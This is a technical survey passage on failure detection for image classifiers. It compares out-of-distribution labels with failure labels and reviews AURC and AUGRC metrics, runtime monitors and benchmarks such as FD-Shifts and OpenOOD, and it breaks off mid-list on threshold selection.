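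Two papers that both report AURC may compute it differently. Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in earlier programs. The first was ordering predictions with equal scores arbitrarily, which added noise because many networks give a confidence of exactly 1 to many inputs. The second was letting the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the program could measure, which favoured methods with many predictions tied at the highest score. Gogulapati handles ties by averaging over all orders. Albzour and Lam divide the area by the range of coverage they measured, which makes their values slightly larger than under the usual definition. They also warn that pooling the predictions from several separately trained models can give quite a different AURC from averaging the models' individual values.

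AUGRC is easier than AURC to recover from published results, because a reader can calculate it from a system's accuracy and failure AUROC on the same test set. Calculating AURC requires the full ranking of right and wrong predictions.

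## Is detecting unfamiliar inputs the same as detecting errors?

AURC and AUGRC both use labels that mark which predictions were wrong. Most tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead use labels that mark which inputs came from outside the training distribution. The two sets of labels agree on inputs from new classes, because a classifier is always wrong about a class it cannot output. On other inputs, they can differ so much that a detector with a perfect score on one set gets a mediocre score on the other.

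### The outlier label and the failure label

Jaeger and colleagues call the mark that an OOD test gives each input an outlier label. It is 1 for an unfamiliar input and 0 for a familiar one, whatever the classifier predicts, whereas the failure label depends on whether the prediction is wrong. Here are the four combinations for the classifier that tells apes from bears:

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
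|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary ape, labelled "ape". A perfect OOD detector accepts it, as it should. | A half-hidden ape, labelled "bear". A perfect OOD detector accepts it, which makes it a silent failure. |
| Unfamiliar input | An unseen breed of ape, labelled "ape". A perfect OOD detector rejects it, so a correct prediction is lost. | A meerkat, labelled "bear". A perfect OOD detector rejects it, as it should. |

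A perfect OOD detector accepts the upper row and rejects the lower one, while a perfect failure detector accepts the left column and rejects the right one.

The usual OOD test can favor a confidence score that lets silent failures through. Suppose a test contains 100 familiar images, 10 of them misclassified, and 100 images from new classes. A score that ranks the 10 familiar errors lowest, then the new-class images, then the 90 correct predictions separates right from wrong perfectly. Its AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs is only 0.90, because the 10 familiar errors rank below all the new-class images. A score that ranks all 100 familiar images above the new-class images has an AUROC of 1.00, although a threshold low enough to accept all 90 correct predictions may also accept the 10 errors.

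Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing errors on familiar inputs from the test when the aim is to measure detection of new classes. Both scores then get 1.00. This removes the reward for accepting errors, but detecting errors on familiar inputs needs a separate test.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on how much the choice of label matters. It studies runtime monitors, components that reject unsafe predictions while a system is running. The paper defines a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly and calls all other inputs "out-of-model-scope". Detecting out-of-model-scope inputs is therefore the same as detecting failures. Unlike the ideal out-of-distribution detector, which is the same for every network trained on a given dataset, the ideal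 monitor depends on the network.

Brightening the CIFAR-10 test images illustrates the difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors. A 34-layer network classifies 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Suppose a test combines the 10,000 original images with the same images at a factor of 3, and counts the brightened ones as unfamiliar. The network makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened images. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects every brightened image, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%. But more than half of the predictions it rejects, 5,520 of 10,000, are correct. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar images and 0.75 for detecting errors.

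Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it rejected.

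On the new-class sets, even a detector that perfectly separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was lower still on the altered images and the adversarial attacks. Precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other shifts, because the network often classified those inputs correctly.

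The recall figure depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network. If a share $q$ of the inputs comes from new classes and the classifier gets a share $r$ of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect OOD detector's recall of errors is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}.$$

With an error rate of 6.3% on familiar images, recall of errors is 94% when half the inputs come from new classes, but 46% when only 5% do. A deployed system that rarely receives inputs from new classes could therefore miss a much larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest.

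Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the softmax baseline, the energy score, versions of both that first clip unusually large feature values (ReAct), the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which fits the smallest possible box around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside it. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors with the failure label, but it did not stand out with the outlier label. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with the failure label. For each of the five monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the value with the best balance of precision and recall, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of choosing a threshold in practice.

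A monitor meant to detect errors should also be built differently from one meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. An OOD detector treats all the training images as familiar, including those the network misclassifies. For failure detection, it makes little sense to use a misclassified image as an example of what is safe. In a test of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the others of their class, which stretched the monitor's boxes. Leaving them out raised the monitor's average recall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68.

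### Where familiar ends

The outlier label also has no clear point at which it should change from 0 to 1. At a brightness factor of 2, the network still classifies four in five images correctly. Whoever builds the test has to decide whether images at that brightness count as unfamiliar.

Researchers have dealt with covariate shift in three ways, according to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). Some count all shifted images as familiar, because they want classifiers to cope with them, while others count them all as unfamiliar. More recent work sorts them one by one. Averly and Chao do this by whether the model's prediction is right, which they call "model-specific OOD". Whether to reject an input then depends on the particular model, as *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out. *TrustLoRA* (2025) has the same goal,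 which it calls failure detection and which means accepting right predictions on known classes and rejecting both new classes and misclassified shifted images.

OOD scores fall even on shifted images that the classifier gets right. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven OOD detectors on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and a set of new-class images. Correctly classified corrupted images often scored as low as images from new classes, or lower. When the threshold rejected 75% of the new-class images, all seven detectors discarded many more correct predictions on the shifted datasets than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

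Shin and Kim measured the effect directly, by testing OOD scores on how well they separate right from wrong predictions within shifted images of known classes. These are failure AUROCs, averaged over 77 shifted versions of ImageNet:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
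| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

On ViT-B/16, a widely used image model, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than random at detecting errors, because inputs the model classified correctly tended to look more unfamiliar than those it got wrong. It did reasonably well on the other two networks but never beat the softmax baseline. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* cites three earlier studies for the same general finding, that techniques tuned for OOD detection tend to do worse at detecting failures.

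Unfamiliarity does carry some information about errors. Shin and Kim measured how unusual an image was *for its predicted class*, using only the part of the features that the main patterns in the training data don't explain. Adding this measure to the softmax baseline raised the failure AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, but only from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16.

### Do OOD detectors even detect unfamiliar inputs?

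In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption made so far that OOD detectors are good at detecting inputs from another distribution. They argue that feature-based scores measure only how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and that logit-based scores measure only how unsure the classifier is about the input's label. Neither property is the same as coming from another distribution, and in their view a better scoring formula cannot remove the difference.

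In their simplest demonstration, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, was given pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

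Li, Lu and colleagues built an oracle to test how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple linear classifier the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, with labels marking the outliers. Real detectors don't have these labels, because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, but the result does show that the information needed to separate the groups is at best hard to extract.

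A second oracle showed that errors also arise because distances use all the features, including many that don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. The researchers compressed the features to between 32 and 256 dimensions, using the unfamiliar images to choose the number that worked best. This improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the dimensions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so there is no way to choose them before deployment.

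Scores based on logits can also confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the classifier unsure of the label even though the photographs are familiar. The scores separated these photographs from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often received confident scores. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

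*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same gap between an oracle and real detectors on a different set of tests. It also found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some poor results in OOD detection may come from the tests rather than the methods.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li, Lu and colleagues found that more data and bigger models help, but slowly. A very large model trained on internet-scale data still had an oracle error above 5% on new-class images that resemble ImageNet. Combining features with logits improved only some results.

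Disagreement among several networks is meant to indicate ignorance, but it has a more basic limitation. As the training data for the known classes grow, the networks become more alike and disagree less, even on unfamiliar inputs such as dogs. Disagreement therefore does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar, since dogs remain unfamiliar however much data the networks have on the known classes.

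Another method adds an extra class for "anything else" and trains it on examples. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. Judged by the failure label, outlier exposure is therefore a poor choice wherever corrupted images are more common than new classes.

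A different approach is to drop the classifier and model the training data directly, so that an input with low probability counts as unfamiliar. But how probable an input is among familiar data says nothing about how probable it is among unfamiliar data, and Bayes' rule requires both:

$$\frac{p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{p(\text{familiar} \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}.$$

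Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which a less accurate model of the familiar inputs is better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre of the familiar data far below zero rates higher numbers as more suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.92.

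### Two criticisms with different conclusions

Guérin and colleagues and Li, Lu and colleagues both criticise OOD detection, but they propose different changes. Li, Lu and colleagues accept the goal of finding inputs from another distribution, at least for new classes, and ask for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input is from one. For mild covariate shifts, they would often prefer a classifier that handles the shifted inputs correctly to a detector that flags them. Guérin and colleagues want to replace the goal of OOD detection. The detector that Li, Lu and colleagues call for would be the perfect OOD detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated, and it would still accept every error on familiar inputs.

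Some of the faults that Li, Lu and colleagues find also look different when the goal is to detect errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. One of their tests uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They count sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as unfamiliar, and report that over 95% of them were accepted on the basis of their uncertainty scores. But SNLI has the same three labels, so BART can classify those pairs correctly, and accepting a pair it classifies correctly is not a mistake.

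| Case | By the outlier label | By the failure label |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects a familiar photograph that shows several objects | a mistake | justified if the label is wrong |
| The system accepts an SNLI pair that the model labels correctly | a mistake | what it should do |
| The system accepts a dog as a "cat" | a mistake | a mistake |

If the dog's features match those of a cat, every score computed from those features will be the same for both, so no threshold can reject the dog and keep the cat. Switching to the failure label makes the test fairer, but it doesn't add the information needed to tell the two apart.

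### The case for OOD detection

Supporters of OOD detection have several answers, and they deserve to be taken one at a time.

The main argument for treating them as the same is that a classifier has no right answer to give for an input from a new class. In their survey, Yang and colleagues treat new classes as the field's central concern and say that a model should make no prediction for them. This is correct. Every prediction for a new class is wrong, so the lower left cell of the table is empty for these inputs, and rejecting them never discards a right prediction. Li, Sha and colleagues also found that OOD scores added a good deal to the softmax baseline when the new classes looked very different from the known ones, but little when they looked similar. However, the argument covers only unfamiliar inputs, the lower row of the table. It doesn't justify crediting a detector for accepting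 errors on familiar inputs, and a system that only looks for new classes needs another way to catch those errors.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) offers another defence, arguing that a covariate shift can leave an input without enough usable information to justify a confident prediction. The system should then discard the prediction as unreliable, even if it happens to be right. Evaluating with the failure label would count the lucky guess as a success and penalize the score that rejected it.

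This penalty usually does little harm. If a classifier guesses among ten classes on unreadable images, about 90% of its guesses are wrong, so a score that ranks all of them low matches the failure label most of the time. It is penalized slightly for the 10% that are correct by luck, but so is every other score, because nothing in the image distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

The objection has more force when a classifier can often guess correctly without evidence. Suppose a scanner fault turns some slides completely white, and 5% of patients have a tumour. A classifier that answers "no tumour" for every white slide is right 95% of the time. If it is right on only 90% of the readable slides, a confidence score does better on the failure label by accepting the white slides first. No doctor would want that, since a white slide contains no evidence about the patient. Whether a prediction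 is right is therefore not quite enough to decide whether to trust it. It would help to count a missed tumour as a much larger error than a false alarm, because every error on a white slide is a missed tumour. A separate check that the slide shows some tissue would also help.

Yang and colleagues also define OOD detection as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" cover cautious uses, such as some medical ones, where a hospital may want predictions only for images just like the training data. Under that policy, the detector should reject an unfamiliar image even if the model's prediction is right, so the outlier label is the proper target. But someone has to define "just like", and the brightened photographs show how hard that is. The hospital would also still want to detect errors on the images it accepts.

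Some tasks have no classifier, so there are no predictions that could be wrong. Examples include spotting defects on an assembly line or unusual rocks on a space mission. Yang and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection, where the unusual item is often a fault, from novelty detection, where it may be worth studying or learning from. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label suits such tasks. They criticize papers whose stated purpose is to detect a classifier's failures but which test something else, and they include most work on OOD detection in this group.

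The outlier label stays the same when the network changes, but the detectors' results still depend on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked on it.

### When the whole stream of inputs shifts

Hospitals and companies also watch for shifts across many inputs at once, for instance after a new scanner arrives. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this purpose, in which a set of images is out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition applies to a set of images and a particular classifier, so it doesn't determine whether any single image is out of distribution.

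*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an alarm about chest X-rays might indicate. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can find it, task-relevant if it affects the classifier's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

The researchers first constructed shifts that were detectable but could not change the predictions. The last layer of a classifier computes each output, or logit, as a weighted sum of features, so some changes to the features cancel out. If an output is the sum of two features, for example, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it the same. The two public X-ray classifiers in the study had 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, so many such changes were possible. The researchers applied six of them, and the predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. A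 monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, while a monitor on the logits never did.

They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur, rotation and noise. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. The researchers also used each signal to predict how much the Brier score would worsen, testing on a kind of alteration and a classifier that the prediction rule had not seen. The average change in the output probabilities predicted this with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average worsening. Although the feature monitor raised more alarms, the feature signals did no better than that guess.

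However, the result depends on what counts as harm. A secondary analysis instead measured how well the classifiers ranked sick patients above healthy ones. On that measure, one of the feature signals gave the best predictions, and the average change in probabilities did worse than guessing. This is some reason not to name one monitor as best. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration, so a real shift can do some good.

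The evidence is limited because both classifiers fell short of the accuracy standard that the researchers had set in advance, and because artificial alterations only roughly approximate a new hospital or scanner. In two further networks that met their own standard, the feature monitor again flagged all six shifts that could not matter, and the logit monitor flagged none.

Each of these monitors compares a batch of 200 new images with 200 reference images and produces one alarm for the batch. It can detect that every X-ray has become slightly brighter, even if no single one looks odd. It cannot identify which of the 200 diagnoses a doctor should check, so it can supplement a confidence score but not replace one. Badea and colleagues recommend checking the scanner settings and image processing when a feature alarm occurs without a change in outputs. Recalibrating the classifier or withdrawing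 it should wait for evidence from the outputs, from later diagnoses or from a rule agreed in advance.

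## What must a benchmark covering all failure sources include?

A deployed classifier may meet ordinary images, blurred ones, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes, so a test with only one of these can't show how many errors a confidence score will let through. Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark that covers them all:

1. One metric ranks all the methods. It works for any confidence score and counts the method's effect on the classifier's accuracy.
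2. The test data contain a varied and finely graded set of failure sources, as benchmarks for robustness do.
3. If there is a classifier whose errors the method should detect, those errors are the target, rather than a substitute such as whether the input is familiar.

Either AURC or AUGRC can serve as the single metric, and the failure label is the right target. Covering varied failure sources takes more work because somebody has to collect the data.

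### The neglect of covariate shift

Researchers who try to prevent errors had already done much of the work of simulating realistic ones. Their test sets included slides from new hospitals, satellite images from other seasons, unseen breeds of animals and 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Jaeger and colleagues ask why nobody had put similar effort into testing error detection, given how much care it takes to simulate realistic errors.

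Outside OOD detection, researchers tested almost entirely on familiar images. Among the exceptions, one study measured uncertainty on corrupted images, another tested selective classification under sub-class shift but compared classifiers rather than scores, and a third studied question answering in unfamiliar subject areas. In OOD detection, many researchers had begun to favour testing on "near" new classes, such as the meerkat. Jaeger and colleagues call "near" misleading, since a blurred ape or an unseen breed of ape is nearer still, and nobody tested OOD detectors on those.

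Covariate shift can produce most of a classifier's errors. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments on BREEDS, an ordinary network misclassified 7.3% of images of familiar varieties and 36.4% of images of unseen ones. If it received equal numbers of both, five in six errors would come from the unseen varieties. Three years after the first version of Jaeger and colleagues' paper, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still described covariate shift as a critical but underexplored problem for selective classification.

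### How FD-Shifts is built

Jaeger and colleagues built their benchmark, FD-Shifts, from existing data sets. This table lists its main covariate shifts. The accuracies are for a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, with the softmax baseline as its confidence score.

| Data set | Covariate shift | Familiar test images | Shifted test images | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
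| CAMELYON-17 | cancer slides from another hospital | 32,560 | 85,054 | 94.0% | 73.9% |
| iWildCam | wildlife photographs from other camera sites | 7,154 | 42,791 | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| BREEDS | unseen varieties of 13 broad classes | 9,000 | 167,592 | 92.7% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 corruptions at five strengths | 9,000 | 750,000 | 94.3% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 corruptions at five strengths | 9,000 | 750,000 | 75.1% | 47.4% |

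Another test uses CIFAR-100 to create a sub-class shift. The dataset's 100 classes form 20 families of five, such as flowers or insects. The network learns to predict the family from images of four of its classes, then has to assign images of the fifth to the same family. The researchers dropped one family, "vehicles 2", because it overlapped with "vehicles 1". That left 19 unseen classes with 600 images each.

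The researchers test classifiers on new classes in two ways. For SVHN (house numbers) and iWildCam, they withhold a random 40% of the classes from training, redrawn for each run. They also test the SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on images from one another's data sets and from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They treat the shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as near and the other shifts between data sets as far.

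The benchmark uses convolutional networks, ranging from a small one for SVHN to ResNet-50 for CAMELYON-17, iWildCam and BREEDS, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to each task. Jaeger and colleagues added the transformer because the leading version of the Mahalanobis distance relied on it. If they had compared that version with a softmax baseline on a weaker network, they would have credited the distance with the transformer's accuracy, so they computed other scores on the transformer as well.

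Within each type, every method uses the same architecture and training procedure, so any change in accuracy comes from the method. Most results are averages over five training runs. CAMELYON-17 has ten runs for the convolutional network, because its results varied so much, and BREEDS has two.

The training was not entirely fixed. For each method that doesn't need dropout to compute its score, the researchers used 1,000 validation images to decide whether to train with it, and they also tuned the payoff in Deep Gamblers. On CIFAR-100, the dropout choice gave ConfidNet a classifier with 73.3% accuracy and the softmax baseline one with 75.1%. ConfidNet doesn't alter the classifier it is attached to, so this gap doesn't reflect the quality of its scoring, but the lower accuracy still worsens its AURC.

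BREEDS is also a weaker test of unseen varieties for the transformer than for the convolutional networks. It consists of ImageNet photographs, and the transformer had trained on ImageNet, so that training probably included many of the varieties counted as unseen in BREEDS.

### Removing the familiar errors

FD-Shifts leaves misclassified inputs from known classes out of its new-class tests, so that accepting them does not improve a method's result. Counting them as failures would also achieve this, but the result would then measure how well the method detects both misclassifications and new classes. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to measure only how well it detects new classes.

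Removing the classifier's errors on familiar classes from the evaluation can change the ranking of scores substantially. On iWildCam with new classes, the Deep Gamblers reserve score ranked first of 12 by AUROC under the usual protocol, but eighth once those errors were removed. On SVHN, where the classifier makes few errors, most scores moved by at most one place.

The disadvantage is that the new-class result no longer shows how many errors a system would accept in total. Preventing errors also improves the result only slightly, by leaving more correct predictions in the test. When CIFAR-10 classifiers receive SVHN images, raising their accuracy on familiar images from 94.3% to 98.8% prevents about 400 errors but lowers the best achievable AURC only from 0.409 to 0.398.

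### How the mix of test data drives the score

Those AURCs are high because most of the inputs in the test are failures. The convolutional network gets about 8,490 of the 9,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images right, and the test adds all 26,032 images from SVHN. The share of failures, $r$, is therefore 26,032 out of about 34,520, or 75.4%. This agrees with the 24.6% accuracy that Jaeger and colleagues report for the test. Even a score that ranks every right prediction above every failure gets

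$$\text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r) = 0.754 + 0.246 \times (-1.402) = 0.409.$$

The softmax baseline scored 0.429. Nearly all of that comes from the proportions of the test, and only 0.020 from faults in the ranking. The same calculation for other tests of the softmax baseline gives:

| Classifier and test data | Failure share | Best possible AURC | Measured AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
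| CIFAR-10, familiar images only | 5.7% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 93.7% |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 29.4% | 0.048 | 0.055 | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 54.1% | 0.184 | 0.198 | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with SVHN as new classes | 75.4% | 0.409 | 0.429 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with SVHN as new classes | 79.4% | 0.469 | 0.533 | 88.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline separates failures from correct predictions better when the failures are SVHN images than when they are errors on familiar images, but its AURC is 76 times as high with SVHN. AURC also depends on the share of failures, and the size of each data set determines that share here. With 1,000 SVHN images instead of 26,032, the best possible AURC would be 0.006.

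Comparing methods within a single test is still reasonable, since all of them are tested on nearly the same mix. Averaging AURC across tests is riskier because some tests can count far more than others. In an average of the softmax baseline's results over its five CIFAR-10 tests (familiar images, corrupted images and three sets of new classes), SVHN would account for 45% of the total and the familiar images for 0.6%. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting every test separately, but readers must then decide how much each one matters.

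The mix can also decide which method wins. Failure AUROC is an average over errors, and every right prediction in a test of familiar images and new classes is on a familiar image. One can therefore combine the two published results for any mix. With $E$ familiar errors and $N$ new-class images,

$$\text{failure AUROC}_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{E \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{familiar}} + N \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}}{E + N}.$$

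On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 93.7% for familiar errors and 95.8% for SVHN images, compared with 92.6% and 97.6% for the maximum logit. The classifier makes about 513 familiar errors, so with $N$ SVHN images the maximum logit is better when $1.8N > 1.1 \times 513$, or when $N$ is above roughly 310. The softmax baseline is therefore the better choice if SVHN images are expected to make up less than about 3% of all inputs, and the maximum logit is better if they are expected to make up more. AUGRC gives the same answer, because both scores share one classifier. A benchmark that reports only one mix of inputs would not show that the better score depends on the mix.

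### Errors and new classes in one test

Shortly before FD-Shifts, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) combined misclassification and OOD detection into a single pooled test in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. They called the task unknown detection. An input is "unknown" if the classifier labels it wrongly, whether or not its class appeared in training, so their target is the failure label. They chose AURC as their main metric for the same reason Ashukha and colleagues had given against comparing AUROCs between classifiers.

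Their smaller benchmark splits each family of five classes in CIFAR-100 into two familiar classes and three near new classes. For example, a classifier that has learned orchids and roses might have to reject a tulip. The far new classes are house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. A larger benchmark splits ImageNet in much the same way, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to decide which classes are near.

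In the CIFAR version, the classifier with the softmax baseline gets 74.4% of 4,000 familiar images right. If one pools all the test images, the failures are:

| Source of the failures | Number | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | about 1,020 | 3% |
| Near new classes | 6,000 | 20% |
| House numbers, scenes and textures | 13,640 | 44% |
| Random noise | 10,000 | 33% |

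The classifier is right on only about 9% of the inputs, so a perfect confidence score would get an AURC of about 0.70 and a random one 0.91. The softmax baseline got 0.773.

Because the pool contains so few errors on familiar images, a method can do badly on them with little effect on its pooled score. Kim and colleagues tested a version of the energy score that retrains the classifier on additional outlier images. Its AURC on familiar images alone was more than twice that of the softmax baseline (0.162 against 0.075, where lower is better), but its AURC on the pooled test was slightly better (0.762 against 0.773). Monte Carlo dropout was more accurate than the baseline and had a better AURC on familiar images (0.066), but a worse one on the pool (0.792). It was also worse at detecting noise, where results varied widely between training runs. The pool has one image of pure noise for every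 three failures, a proportion that few deployed classifiers encounter.

Kim and colleagues' benchmark does not include covariate shift. They note that a classifier of dogs and cats needn't treat a new breed of dog as unknown, whereas a classifier of breeds must. But they don't test whether a score accepts the new breed when the dog-and-cat classifier correctly calls it a dog.

### Counting shifted images as familiar

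Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) make the opposite choice in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of about 40 OOD detection methods. Its "full-spectrum" setting adds three sets of shifted images to the ordinary ImageNet test: corrupted photographs, renditions in other styles and a newly collected test set. These images all count as familiar because their classes are known, and a detector has to separate them from images from new classes.

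Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't reject an image just because it is blurred. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and a detector that rejects every blurred image discards some that the classifier could have recognized. Existing detectors did reject many such images. When images like these were counted as known on ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting new classes similar to the known ones fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax baseline.

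However, part of that fall may be desirable. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary test images and 54.4% in the full-spectrum setting, so more than two in five of the predictions that a detector should accept under this protocol are wrong. The protocol penalises a score that assigns lower confidence to a misclassified blurred dog than to a new-class image, even though a system should reject both. *ImageNet-OOD* points out that failure detection avoids this penalty by counting only correctly classified shifted images as familiar.

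With that one label change, the full-spectrum images would make a useful failure test. They already combine ordinary images, several covariate shifts and new classes, and they are larger and more detailed than the CIFAR images that FD-Shifts uses to test corruption.

### Flaws in the test images

Both rival benchmarks screen their new classes more carefully than FD-Shifts does. Older OOD tests used copies of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN that were full of artificial noise from careless resizing, so a detector could pick out the new classes by the noise alone. Kim and colleagues cite a published AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and resized LSUN as the new classes. When they used properly resized images and their own 40 familiar classes, the AUROC was 51.8%, about as good as guessing.

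Zhang and colleagues exclude the old resized Tiny ImageNet for the same reason. Jaeger and colleagues used it, so their results for new classes from Tiny ImageNet may look too good, particularly for scores that respond to unusual textures.

Some Tiny ImageNet classes also appear in CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from their CIFAR tests, and Kim and colleagues removed 42 of the 200 classes. Jaeger and colleagues kept all 10,000 test images, so their benchmark, FD-Shifts, counts a prediction as a failure even when the classifier correctly labels an image from an overlapping class.

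Labels can be ambiguous even for known classes. Jaeger and colleagues inspected the most confident wrong predictions and found photographs that fit two classes, such as a bird in front of a monitor in BREEDS, or people with a fish in the CIFAR-100 families. They suggest that the CIFAR-100 families, which were not designed for testing sub-class shift, are poorly suited to it.

### Will the threshold still hold?

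Operators normally choose a system's threshold on familiar data. After a shift, the same threshold can let through many more errors, even if the score ranks predictions as well as before.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 familiar images right, and the threshold accepts 90% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. The system then accepts 810 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, a selective risk of 2.4%. On images from a new scanner, the classifier gets only 600 of 1,000 right. If the threshold still accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rates, the system accepts 540 right predictions and 80 wrong ones, and the risk is 12.9%. The risk rises fivefold only because errors are more common. If the shift also raises the scores of wrong predictions, the risk rises further.

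Jaeger and colleagues' test of a 15% risk limit on CIFAR-100, which held on familiar images but began to fail on corrupted ones, used ConfidNet and an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv. The algorithm takes a maximum risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$, and then finds the threshold with the highest coverage for which

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{selective risk} > r^*) < \delta.$$

A smaller $\delta$ leads to a more cautious threshold. As corruption increased, thresholds with a larger $\delta$ broke the limit before the more cautious ones did. Choosing a small $\delta$ provides some margin against a shift, but nobody can tell in advance how much blur it will cover. The guarantee accounts only for chance in drawing a sample from familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues describe guarantees under unknown shifts as an open problem, and their test covers only one score on one data set.

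A broader study came from Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They used four scores on two networks for each of three data sets, which makes 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. The test data always contained familiar images and one threat, and the target was the classifier's errors. What varied was the data used to choose the threshold:

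- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the coming threat;
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats;
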